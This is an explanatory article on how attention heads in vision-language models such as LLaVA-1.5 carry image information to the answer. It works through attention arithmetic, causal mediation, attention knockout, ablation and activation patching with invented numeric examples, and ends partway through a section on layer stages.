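# How attention heads carry image information to text in vision-language models

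## How an image enters a language model and reaches the answer

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and replies in text. It usually consists of a vision encoder that turns an image into vectors, a language model that writes the reply, and a small network that connects the two. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a neural network's output by the operations of its internal components, want to know how the image's content gets from those vectors to the place where the model produces its answer. The models discussed here are transformers, in which attention heads are the components that move information from one place to another.

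The example in this section is a photograph of a dog and the question "What is the main object in the image?", which Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) put to ten models in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*. The model used here is LLaVA-1.5-7B, from *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). It is small and old by current standards, but its parameters are public and its design is simple. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) chose it as a baseline for that reason in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*.

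### From photograph to image tokens

LLaVA-1.5 pads the photograph to a square and resizes it to 336 × 336 pixels. Its vision encoder, a 24-layer transformer called CLIP ViT-L/14, cuts the square into patches of 14 × 14 pixels. Since 336 / 14 = 24, there are 24 × 24 = 576 patches, each with three colour values per pixel, or 588 numbers. Hugging Face's configuration file for the model, *llava-1.5-7b-hf / config.json*, lists the image and patch sizes, and Hugging Face's documentation page *LLaVa* gives 576 as the length of one image's sequence.

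Inside the encoder, every patch can exchange information with every other. The output vector for a patch on the dog's ear may therefore also contain information about the sofa behind it, so a vector's position in the grid is only a rough guide to its contents. LLaVA-1.5 takes the vectors from the encoder's second-to-last layer and drops one extra vector that belongs to no patch, leaving 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each.

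These vectors have the wrong width for the language model, and nothing in CLIP's training fitted them to it. The connector, a small network between the two, makes the conversion. In the first LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) described in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the connector was a single matrix $W$, so that a patch vector $z_i$ became $h_i = W z_i$. LLaVA-1.5 has two layers with a smooth non-linear function, GELU, between them:

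$$h_i = W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1 z_i + b_1) + b_2$$

The result has 4,096 numbers, the same width as the language model's word vectors. In the 13B version, the width is 5,120 (*X-LLaVA*, 2024). The connector processes each patch vector separately, so it turns 576 patch vectors into 576 image tokens. Other model families merge neighbouring patches at this point. InternVL-3.5, for instance, turns each two-by-two block into one token.

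Image tokens are called tokens partly by analogy. A text token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary (about 32,000 entries here), and the model looks up its vector in a table. An image token is a vector in the same space, but it has no vocabulary entry to indicate its meaning.

The language model that receives the tokens is called the backbone. In LLaVA-1.5-7B it is Vicuna-7B, a chat model previously trained only on text. The first stage of LLaVA's training updates only the connector, using captioned images, and keeps the encoder and backbone frozen. The second stage trains the connector and backbone together on instructions and questions about images. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, attributes most of LLaVA's multimodal behaviour to this second stage and little to the architecture. The backbone has no components dedicated to images, so the heads that read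 image tokens are a text model's heads after further training.

The image and text tokens form a single sequence. The patches enter it row by row. In the notation of *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the patch in row $r$ and column $c$ of a grid with $W$ columns has index $rW + c$, counting from zero. In a grid of 24 columns, the patch in row 10, column 5 has index 245, and the patch directly below it has index 269. The LLaVA-1.5 prompt format starts with "USER:", followed by the 576 image tokens, the question and "ASSISTANT:". The tokens in the question are called question tokens, and those in the fixed text around the image and question are called template tokens. Kim and colleagues note that the tokenizer splits "ASSISTANT:" into five tokens, the last of which is the colon. This colon is the final token of the prompt, and the backbone predicts the first token of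 the answer from its position.

### What an attention head computes

Each position in the sequence has a vector called the residual stream, which starts as the image token or word vector at that position. In every layer, the attention heads add to this vector, and then a feed-forward block, a small network that works on each position separately, adds to it again. The stream after any layer is therefore the sum of the starting vector and all the additions so far, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stressed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A later component can cancel an earlier addition only by adding its negative.

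After the last layer, the model compares the final token's stream with every entry in the vocabulary and gives each entry a score, called a logit. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If "dog" has the highest probability, the model writes "dog". For a longer answer, the model appends each new token to the sequence and repeats the procedure, but a one-word answer depends almost entirely on the first prediction.

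A head works with four learned matrices. From the stream $x_i$ at each position it computes a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i \qquad k_i = W_K x_i \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ determine how much $i$ takes from $j$. Their dot product, divided by the square root of the vectors' length $d$, goes through a softmax, which makes all the weights positive and makes them sum to one:

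$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, maps it back to the full width with $W_O$, and adds the result to the stream:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

The formula for the weights comes from *Attention Is All You Need*, by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, which introduced the transformer. The formula divides by $\sqrt{d}$ because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push the softmax into a range where training barely changes its output. The formulas above omit two steps. The backbone rescales the stream before each head reads it, and it rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so that the score also reflects how far apart two tokens are.

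All heads in a layer run in parallel on the same incoming stream, and the model adds their outputs together. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to the usual description, in which the model concatenates the heads' results and multiplies them by one large matrix. Researchers can therefore treat one head's contribution as a definite vector, and remove or replace it.

*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5's backbone has 32 layers. A Hugging Face configuration file for a sister model with the same backbone also lists 32 layers, with 32 heads per layer and a stream 4,096 numbers wide. The backbone therefore has 32 × 32 = 1,024 heads, each with queries, keys and values of 4,096 / 32 = 128 numbers. The vision encoder also has attention heads, but from here on "head" means a head of the backbone.

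### A head with three tokens

You can do the arithmetic by hand if the vectors are short. Suppose the sequence has three positions: one image token, one question token and the final token. The stream has two numbers per position. The first stands for "dog" and the second for "an object is wanted here", though real streams have no such labels. The invented head has vectors of length $d = 1$, so the scaling has no effect. It takes its query from the second number, takes its key and value from the first, and writes its output back into the first.

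| Position | Stream before | Query | Key | Value | Attention weights | Stream after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, image token | (2, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 on itself | (4, 0) |
| 2, question token | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.731 on 1, 0.269 on itself | (1.46, 0.5) |
| 3, final token | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.787 on 1, 0.107 on 2, 0.107 on itself | (1.57, 1) |

The final token's scores are 1 × 2 = 2 against the image token and 0 against the question token and itself. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 1, which sum to 9.39, so the image token gets a weight of 7.39 / 9.39 = 0.787. The weighted sum of the values is 0.787 × 2 = 1.57, since the other two values are zero. The head adds 1.57 to the first number of the final token's stream, which now holds information about the dog.

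The attention weight determines how much of the image token's value reaches the final token, and the value determines what information is passed on. If the image token's value had been zero, the final token would still have put 0.787 of its attention on the image token but received nothing from it. Elhage and colleagues make the general point that where a head reads from and what it passes on are separable because different matrices govern them.

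### The causal mask

In the table, the question token receives nothing from the final token, and the image token receives nothing from either of the others, because the causal mask lets a position attend only to itself and to earlier positions. The formulas express this as the restriction $j \le i$. In practice, the model sets the forbidden scores to minus infinity before the softmax, and since the exponential of minus infinity is zero, the corresponding weights are zero. Language models need the mask because they learn to predict each token from the ones before it, and without the mask they could copy the token they are supposed to predict.

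In LLaVA-1.5's prompt, the tokens of "USER:" come before the image, so the mask prevents them from holding any information about it. The top-left image token can't attend to any other image token, while the bottom-right one can attend to all of them. The question tokens and the final token can attend to all 576 image tokens.

Image tokens cannot attend to the question. For a given photograph, the streams at the image positions therefore have the same values in all 32 layers whether the user asks about the main object or the colour of the sofa. This means the backbone cannot use the question to pick out the dog at those positions. That selection has to happen when text positions attend to the image positions, through queries that depend on the question.

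This holds only because the image comes before the question. When Liu, Li and colleagues trained the original LLaVA, they put the image before or after the first question at random. When the question came first, the image tokens could attend to it.

### Two routes to the answer

The feed-forward blocks, the rescaling steps and the final comparison with the vocabulary each work within a single position. Only attention moves information between positions, so anything from the photograph that affects the first answer token must pass through at least one attention head. The mask leaves two main routes for this information.

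On the direct route, image information passes straight from the image tokens to the final token. One head in one layer can be enough, as in the table. But the final token is a colon, and its word vector contains nothing about main objects. Its query can fit the question only if other heads in an earlier layer have brought information from the question tokens to the colon.

On the text-mediated route, image information passes first to the question tokens and from them to the final token. This requires at least two heads in different layers, because heads in the same layer all read the residual stream before any of them writes to it. A question token such as "object" can combine information from the image and the question, and the final token can then read the result without attending to the image.

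The mask also allows image information to pass through the template tokens (the pieces of "ASSISTANT" between the question and the colon), a route that neither name covers. A model can also use more than one route at once. In the table, the question token already holds 1.46 of "dog" after the first layer. If a head in the next layer copied that number to the final token, the total there would be 1.57 + 1.46 = 3.03, and the total alone would not show how much came by each route. Experiments are needed to find out which route a given model relies on.

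### Why ask which heads

The image takes up 576 positions in this prompt, and Kim and colleagues put the text at about 20 tokens. The image therefore fills about 96 per cent of the sequence and enters the backbone as 576 × 4,096, or about 2.4 million, numbers. The model must produce the answer from the 4,096 numbers at a single position, the colon. Most of the information in the image tokens is not used to produce the word "dog", and the attention heads determine which of it reaches the colon.

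Many attention heads could carry the image information. On the direct route, each of 1,024 heads has a weight on each of 576 image tokens, which makes 589,824 weights for one prediction. On the text-mediated route, the natural unit is a pair of heads, one in an earlier layer and one in a later layer, and 32 layers of 32 heads allow 507,904 such pairs for every question token. The architecture does not determine which heads carry the information. A single head could carry nearly all of it, or hundreds could each carry a little, and the heads involved could differ from one image to another.

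Attention weights alone don't show which heads carry image information to the answer, because a head can give a large weight to a token whose value contributes nothing to the answer. With text, researchers can at least look up which word a head attends to, but they have no such clue for an image token. According to Kim and colleagues, most earlier studies of vision-language models traced the flow of information only to the level of layers, and each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 heads that could be responsible.

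## What it means for an attention head to mediate, and how it is measured

Because attention weights don't show what a head contributes to the answer, researchers change something inside the model and see how the answer changes. Much of the vocabulary for these experiments comes from causal mediation analysis, a set of statistical methods for estimating how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator.

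*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches as a side effect. Patients with a headache tend to take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and through the aspirin, which is the mediator. In a vision-language model, the cause is the content of the image, the mediator is the output of one attention head, and the outcome is the probability of the correct answer.

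### Total, direct and indirect effects

Suppose there are two versions of the dog photograph. The source image contains the dog, and the base image shows the same room with the dog painted out. Let $Y(x, z)$ be the probability of the answer "dog" when the model receives image $x$ and the experimenter sets the head's output to $z$. Let $Z_s$ and $Z_b$ be the outputs that the head produces by itself for the source and base images. Three effects follow:

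$$\text{total} = Y(s, Z_s) - Y(b, Z_b)$$
$$\text{direct} = Y(s, Z_b) - Y(b, Z_b)$$
$$\text{indirect} = Y(b, Z_s) - Y(b, Z_b)$$

The direct effect is the change in the answer when the dog appears but the head's output stays as it was without the dog. The indirect effect is the change when the dog stays absent but the head's output becomes what it would have been with the dog.

Pearl called these effects "natural" because the mediator takes a value it would have taken anyway, whereas in a "controlled" effect the experimenter picks the value. The two can differ, as in Pearl's example of a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. If the aspirin stays at the patient's untreated level of zero, the drug does nothing, so its natural direct effect is zero. If a doctor gives the patient a fixed dose of aspirin, the drug works, so its controlled direct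 effect is not zero.

Natural effects are hard to measure in medicine because they require the same patient to go through both conditions. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought the method to language models, where this difficulty disappears because an experimenter can run the same sentence through the network under any intervention. They studied gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. They then measured how much of the change in the ratio from such substitutions passed through individual neurons and attention heads.

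In an invented example, the probability of "dog" is 0.80 for the source image and 0.05 for the base image, so the total effect is 0.75. Inserting the head's source output into the base run raises the probability to 0.35, an indirect effect of 0.30. Inserting its base output into the source run lowers the probability to 0.60, so the direct effect is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. The direct and indirect effects sum to 0.85, more than the total effect. This can happen because a transformer is not linear. In a linear model, the two effects must sum to the total. Vig and colleagues found that the sum came close to the total in GPT-2 and called this surprising.

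The total effect equals the direct effect plus the loss from removing the head's information from the source run, which here is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. The head's share of the effect is therefore 0.30 when measured by insertion and 0.20 by removal, and neither number is more correct.

The direct effect relative to one head includes everything that bypasses that head, even information that other heads carry through the question tokens, so "direct" has a different meaning here than in "direct route".

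### Attention knockout

Attention knockout prevents some positions from reading others. The experimenter adds a term $M_{ij}$ to the attention scores before the softmax:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d} + M_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d} + M_{im})}$$

$M_{ij}$ is minus infinity if position $i$ cannot attend to position $j$, and zero otherwise. The causal mask works the same way, so knockout adds more minus-infinity entries to it.

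In the three-token example of the previous section, the final token had scores of 2, 0 and 0 and gave the image token a weight of 0.787. If the experimenter blocks the final token from attending to the image token, the weights become 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and the final token receives nothing about the dog from this head. But the question token still holds 1.46 of "dog", and a head in the next layer can bring that to the final token. Knockout at one position in one layer therefore leaves other routes open. It also raises the final token's weights on the question token and on itself from 0.107 to 0.5 each, because the weights must sum to one.

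Schaumlöffel and colleagues blocked attention from all tokens after the image to the image tokens that cover the object. They did this for every head in four consecutive layers at a time, and then in all layers at once. Liu and colleagues used the same design and added a control that blocked attention to an equal number of random image tokens. These experiments show in which layers the text positions receive information about the object. They do not show which heads carry it, although an experimenter could apply the same mask to a single head. If accuracy does not drop after blocking attention in some layers, those layers may be irrelevant, or the text positions may receive the same information in other layers.

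### Zero and mean ablation

Ablation removes a head's contribution from the residual stream. If head $h$ adds the vector $o_i^h$ at position $i$, the experimenter replaces it with zero or with its average $\bar{o}^h$ over a set of inputs:

$$o_i^h \leftarrow 0 \qquad \text{or} \qquad o_i^h \leftarrow \bar{o}^h$$

The choice between mean and zero ablation matters most for heads with a large constant output. Suppose a head writes 5.1 into some direction of the residual stream when the image contains a dog and 4.9 when it doesn't. Mean ablation writes 5.0 in both cases, which removes the difference of 0.2 but keeps the constant. Zero ablation removes both. If later components depend on the constant, the model may then answer wrongly, even though the head carried little information about the dog. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation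 slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports an argument by Chan and colleagues that replacing a head's output with zeros or a mean takes the model too far from activations that could actually occur. For example, a head's average output over images of dogs, cars and kitchens may not resemble any output it produces for a single image. Chan and colleagues instead defend activation patching, which replaces the head's output with its output on another real input.

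Ablation also removes everything a head does, whether or not it concerns the image. A head that copies only the question's words to the final token has the same output for the source and base images, so it mediates none of the image's effect, but removing it can still make the answer wrong.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies a head's output from one run into another. To build their pairs of images, Schaumlöffel and colleagues and Liu and colleagues removed the object and filled the hole using LaMa, a network that reconstructs the background. They kept a pair only if the model recognised the object in the original and failed to do so in the altered image. The procedure for one head has four steps:

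1. Run the model on the source image and save the head's output at the chosen positions.
2. Run it on the base image and record the loss on the correct answer.
3. Run it on the base image again, but overwrite the head's output with the saved one. All later layers then compute their results from the changed stream.
4. Compare the new loss with the losses from the two unpatched runs.

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token of the correct answer. The model doesn't write the answer itself at this point. The experimenter supplies the correct tokens and reads off their probabilities, a practice called teacher forcing. The mediation fraction then expresses the result as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

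$$MF = \frac{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{patched}}}{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{source}}}$$

Suppose the loss is 2.3 for the base image and 0.3 for the source image, so the gap is 2.0. Four invented heads might give these results:

| Head | Loss after patching | Mediation fraction |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.4 | (2.3 − 0.4) / 2.0 = 0.95 |
| Q | 1.3 | (2.3 − 1.3) / 2.0 = 0.50 |
| R | 2.3 | 0 |
| S | 2.7 | (2.3 − 2.7) / 2.0 = −0.20 |

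Head P's source output restores nearly everything the model lost when the dog was removed. A value close to 1 means that this output is enough to recover the answer, given the rest of the base run, but the model may have other ways to get it. Head R's output makes no difference by itself, either because it carries nothing relevant or because it only has an effect in combination with another component's output.

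Head S makes the answer worse. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found many such heads, especially in InternVL-3.5, and suggested that their source activations conflict with those of the base image. Liu and colleagues set the outputs of heads with negative fractions to zero to check whether these heads do harm in ordinary use. Accuracy should have risen if they did, but it fell gradually, by different amounts in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. The negative values seem to come from mixing two incompatible runs.

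The fraction can mislead when the gap between the base and source losses is small. With a base loss of 0.4 and a source loss of 0.3, a chance improvement of 0.05 gives a fraction of 0.5. This is a good reason to use only pairs in which removing the object clearly makes the answer worse.

Its size also depends on the measure of performance. Schaumlöffel and colleagues put perplexity, the exponential of the loss, into the formula where Liu and colleagues put the loss itself. For head Q and an answer of one token, the results would be:

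| Measure | Base | Patched | Source | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.100 | 0.273 | 0.741 | 0.27 |
| Loss | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| Perplexity | 9.97 | 3.67 | 1.35 | 0.73 |

The same patch closes 27, 50 or 73 per cent of the gap, depending on which of the three measures is used. For a single pair of images, all three rank the heads in the same order, but the order can change when results are averaged over many pairs. A fraction of 0.3 in one study is therefore comparable with 0.3 in another only if both used the same measure. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference, the score of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one, because heads add to the residual stream and logits are roughly linear in it. They warn that this measure can mislead, because the wrong answer often has the higher score in the base run, and a patch that only damages the model can lower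 that score and look like an improvement.

### When either head suffices, and when both are needed

Suppose only two heads, A and B, carry information about the dog, and the losses are again 0.3 with the dog and 2.3 without it.

In the first case, each head brings "dog" to the final token, and one copy is enough for the answer. If A is ablated in the source run, B still supplies "dog" and the loss stays at 0.3. Ablating only B also changes nothing, so someone who ablated heads one by one would conclude that neither matters. But patching gives each head a fraction of 1, because putting either head's source output into the base run lowers the loss from 2.3 to 0.3.

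In the second case, the model needs both heads to output "dog", perhaps because A carries the shape and B the fur. Ablating either head in the source run removes that answer. Patching only one head into the base run has no effect, because the other head's output still comes from the image without a dog. Each head therefore gets a fraction of 0, although patching both together would fully restore the answer.

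Heimersheim and Nanda describe these cases as an OR gate and an AND gate. The text-mediated route adds a third arrangement, a chain, in which A copies "dog" from the image to a question token and B copies it from there to the final token. Ablating either head breaks the chain, and patching either one restores the answer. Patching A restores the information that B copies, while patching B inserts a recorded output that already contains what A delivered in the source run.

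| Arrangement | Ablate A | Ablate B | Fraction for A | Fraction for B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | No change | No change | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both needed | Answer lost | Answer lost | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chain | Answer lost | Answer lost | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The fractions sum to 2, 0 and 2, so they can't be read as shares of the total effect. Ten heads with fractions of 0.1 do not necessarily account for the full effect, and a head with a fraction of 0.9 can leave more than 0.1 for the others. Vig and colleagues found that in the smallest standard GPT-2, the effects of changing neurons one at a time summed to 4.0, while changing all of them at once had an effect of 112.3. The effects of many neurons evidently depended on changing others too. For attention heads, the sum differed from the joint effect by no more than 11.3 per cent in any GPT-2 model. That result came from intervening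 on attention weights in a study of gender bias in text, so it doesn't show that heads carrying image information are equally independent.

Patching favours late heads because a head's recorded output includes the results of all earlier layers. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer recognises the combination. When the corrupted prompt replaces both words, patching the neuron restores "Prize", but patching the head does not, because "Peace" is still missing. Someone who checked only whether patching restored the answer would miss the head.

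Ablation in the source run tests whether a head is necessary, and patching into the base run tests whether its output is sufficient. Neither settles whether the model uses the head in a normal run, because some heads start doing a task only when another head fails. Wang and colleagues found such backup heads in GPT-2 small, as Heimersheim and Nanda recount, on sentences where the model must name the person who receives something. In a later study of self-repair, McGrath and colleagues found that backups made up for about 70 per cent of the lost contribution. If a head normally adds 10 to the correct answer's logit, ablating it might lower the logit by only 3. The ablation would understate the head's normal contribution, and the backup would appear active although it does little in a normal run.

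This is why several studies use more than one intervention. Schaumlöffel et al. and Liu et al. both ranked heads by mediation fraction and then zeroed a growing share of them, starting with the highest. Accuracy fell much faster than when they zeroed the same number of heads with fractions near zero. Removing heads in groups helps expose redundancy, since a backup head can't preserve the answer if it is ablated too. The comparison would be stronger if the control heads came from the same layers as the top-ranked heads, because heads with fractions near zero can lie in quite different parts of the network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, sets a higher standard, under which patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement circuit should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to new examples.

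### What exactly gets patched

Two studies can both claim to patch a head and still change different things. A head writes a separate vector at every position, and each of these vectors mixes what the head read from image tokens with what it read from text:

$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j \in \text{image}} a_{ij} v_j + W_O \sum_{j \in \text{text}} a_{ij} v_j$$

Schaumlöffel et al. and Liu et al. replace $o_i$ at all positions of the prompt. In LLaVA-1.5, the image fills about 96 per cent of a typical prompt, so most of the replaced vectors are at image positions. A head that only moves information between image patches can therefore get a high fraction, because its patched output puts traces of the dog back into the image tokens of the painted-out region, and other heads then carry them to the text. The fraction measures the head's part in all visual processing, including but not limited to moving information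 from image to text.

Other studies patch only at the final token. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) does so to find the heads that compute an object's position and those that retrieve its features. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) averages each head's final-token output over many prompts about the same relation and inserts the average into a prompt with an uninformative context. Patching only at the final token misses processing among the image tokens. It also misses the first half of the text-mediated route, since a head that writes "dog" into a question token contributes nothing at the final position. It does count heads that read only text, if the text positions already hold image information.

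The three-token example shows how much the choice of positions to patch can matter. The first head added 1.46 of "dog" at the question token and 1.57 at the final token. A second head then copied the 1.46 to the final token, for a total of 3.03 there. In a base run without the dog, the total is zero. Patching the first head at all positions restores 3.03, which is a fraction of 1 if the total is used to measure the answer. Patching it only at the final token restores 1.57, a fraction of 0.52.

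The narrowest variant changes only the first sum in the formula, which is what the head reads from the image tokens. Kim and colleagues replace this sum with an average and leave what the head reads from text tokens unchanged. They then estimate each head's importance by regression over many such ablations. Their method comes closest to identifying which heads carry information out of the image, but it omits heads that pass that information from one text token to another.

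In their experiments on heads, Vig and colleagues replaced the attention weights but still computed the values from the input. This tests the effect of where a head attends, whereas replacing the head's output tests the combined effect of where it attends and what it passes on.

### The choice of counterfactual image

Patching can only detect heads whose output differs between the two runs, so the choice of the second image determines what the experiment can find. An experimenter working with text can swap one word for another of the same length, but images have no equally simple swap, and early work used random noise instead.

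The noise method comes from a 2022 study by Meng and colleagues of how GPT models recall facts. In what they called causal tracing, they added random numbers to the word vectors until the model failed, then restored single activations to see which ones let the model recall the fact again. Palit and colleagues applied the method in 2023 to BLIP, an older vision-language model in which text positions read the image through separate cross-attention layers. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Palit and colleagues added noise to the image embeddings and concentrated on the feed-forward blocks of BLIP's decoder. BLIP combines the image and text in a separate text encoder, so the study revealed little about how information passes between them.

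A more general problem with noise is that the corrupted vectors are unlike any the model processed in training, so a component that appears to restore the answer may only be repairing this abnormal state. The results also depend on the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding by Zhang and Nanda that the model can recover the right completion with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used.

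Golovanevsky and colleagues replaced the noise with pairs of real photographs that differ in one property, such as a puppy and a goat, each lying on grass. Other pairs differed in the state of an object or in a person's facial expression. The question offered two options, such as "happy or angry", and they measured the difference between the two options' logits. They called their method NOTICE and tested it on BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B.

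In BLIP, noise made only the last feed-forward layers look important, whereas the photograph pairs made the middle layers look important. Pairs made with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that repainted part of a photograph, gave almost the same pattern as the real pairs. Golovanevsky and colleagues took the middle-layer result as a sign that their method works, because earlier studies of language models had also found those layers important. This is weaker evidence than a test on a network with a known mechanism, but the agreement between real and generated pairs supports their conclusion. One weakness of the real pairs is that the backgrounds of two photographs are never identical, so the method relies on the vision encoder being robust to such differences.

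They then patched single heads and looked for those with large effects across all three datasets. BLIP had three. One linked a noun to the image patches that show the object, and another turned attention away from those patches. The LLaVA heads that mattered for both image and text changes did neither. They spread attention evenly over the image but gave little to a few uninformative patches that receive very high weights in most heads. Golovanevsky and colleagues concluded that LLaVA's heads do not link words to image regions, but their experiment can't establish that. Although they also patched LLaVA's heads at the correct answer's token in the question, they selected the heads described above by patching at "Assistant:", the end of the prompt. That selection favours heads that write to the end of the prompt over heads that bring information about the object into the question tokens. They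 also inferred each head's role from where it attends, which need not match what it passes on.

Patching with a matched pair can also identify different heads than patching with a painted-out object. When a goat replaces the puppy, a head that signals "there is an animal on the grass" has the same output in both runs, so patching it has no effect. When the puppy is painted out, that head can get a high fraction, and so can heads that signal where the animal is. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly note that patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish the politicians but misses those that determine that the answer is a country.

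Inpainting further narrows the sample, because the experimenters discard every pair in which the model's answer still includes the object after its removal. If the model still answers "sheep" when shown an empty meadow with a fence, they discard that pair, along with any evidence it holds about heads that help infer the object from its surroundings.

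## Whether the layers divide into stages

Researchers often describe the backbone of a vision-language model as a sequence of stages. Typically, the early layers are said to take in the image, the middle layers to compute the answer, and the late layers to put it into words. The word "stage" can refer to three properties of a range of layers, and most experiments test only one.

Decodability, the weakest property, means that an outside method, such as a small classifier trained on the residual stream, can read some kind of information from these layers. Necessity means that blocking or removing something in these layers makes the answer worse. Dependence means that later layers require the output of these layers for their own computations.

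A classifier might detect the dog in the stream of a question token from layer 8 onwards even if the model never uses that information, so decodability does not imply necessity. Suppose also that the answer gets worse when the question tokens can't read the image in layer 2, and again when they can't read it in layer 10. Both layers are then necessary, but layer 10 might do the same work whether or not layer 2 has done its part. Most readers will take "stages" to imply dependence, where each stage needs the output of the one before it, as on a production line.

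### Two transfers from the image to the question

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested necessity with attention knockout. They used four models: LLaVA-1.5 in its 7B and 13B versions, LLaVA-1.6 with a Vicuna-7B backbone, and a LLaVA-NeXT model built on Llama 3 8B. Their main figures come from LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers. The questions come from GQA, a dataset about real photographs, and fall into six types:

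| Type | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an attribute | What was used to make the door, wood or metal? | 1,000 |
| Choose a category | Which piece of furniture is striated, bed or door? | 1,000 |
| Choose a relation | Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed? | 964 |
| Compare attributes | What is common to the bike and the dog? | 570 |
| Logic about objects | Are there either women or men that are running? | 991 |
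| Query a position | In which part of the image is the dog? | 1,000 |

They chose types on which the 13B model scored above 80 per cent, and for each model they analysed only the questions it answered correctly. The results therefore describe how the models handle fairly easy questions that they answer correctly.

For each layer, the researchers blocked one group of positions from attending to another across a nine-layer window around that layer. They then recorded the relative change in the probability of the answer word, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.32 counts as a 60 per cent drop.

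Blocking the question tokens from attending to the image lowered the probability in two ranges of layers. The first drop, with windows centred on layers 0 to 4, averaged about 60 per cent across the six question types. The second, around layer 10, averaged about 21 per cent in four of the types and was smaller for comparisons and logical questions. Blocking the final token from attending to the question tokens lowered the probability by up to about 30 per cent, mostly in the middle layers. Blocking it from attending to the image had little effect in most types.

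To find out what the two transfers carry, they used GQA's bounding boxes to separate the patches showing the objects in the question from the rest of the image. Blocking the rest of the image accounted for most of the first drop, and blocking the object patches accounted for most of the second. They concluded that the model first moves general information about the whole image into the question tokens, then information about the relevant objects, and finally passes the combined result to the final token.

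The first half of that conclusion is less certain than the second. An object usually covers less than half of the image, so the first drop may partly reflect the larger number of blocked patches. The number of patches can't explain the second drop, where blocking the smaller group had the larger effect. The experiment shows which patches matter but not what information they supply, because the vision encoder has already mixed information between patches.

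Zhang and colleagues did rule out one alternative explanation, that the "general" information came only from a few patches with unusually large vectors, where image encoders sometimes store information about the whole image. When they excluded those patches, on average 3.3 out of 576, the pattern did not change.

The two drops were less distinct in the other models. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first drop was much smaller than in the 13B version. In the Llama 3 model, the curve for the whole image had only one visible drop. Zhang and colleagues still count this as two stages, because the rest of the image mattered more in the lower layers and the object patches mattered more in the layers that followed. But that is a gradual shift within one period of reading, and would be hard to call two separate stages without knowing the 13B result.

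They also tracked how the answer formed using the logit lens, which compares the final token's stream with the vocabulary after each layer as if that layer were the last. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the probability of the lower-case answer rose from near zero to between 20 and 70 per cent around the middle layers, then fell. The capitalised form replaced it after layer 20. This looks like a stage that settles the meaning followed by one that settles the spelling, but the Llama 3 model produced the capitalised form directly, so evidently not every model goes through the lower-case phase.

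### How much the image and question positions predict

Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, used the same six question types to study LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B. After each layer, they averaged the streams at the image positions into one vector and the streams at the question positions into another. They then estimated how well the two vectors predict the answer and divided that predictive information into four parts, a method called partial information decomposition:

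$$\text{total} = \text{shared} + \text{vision-only} + \text{language-only} + \text{joint}$$

Either vector alone provides the shared information. Only the image positions provide the vision-only part, and only the question positions provide the language-only part. The joint part requires both vectors together.

For example, suppose every photograph contains a dog and a cat, one black and one white, and the question asks for the colour of one of them. Neither the photograph nor the question determines the answer alone, so all the information is joint. Once attention has copied the right animal's colour from the image to a question token, the question positions alone determine the answer. The information is then called language-only because of where it is now, even though it came partly from the image.

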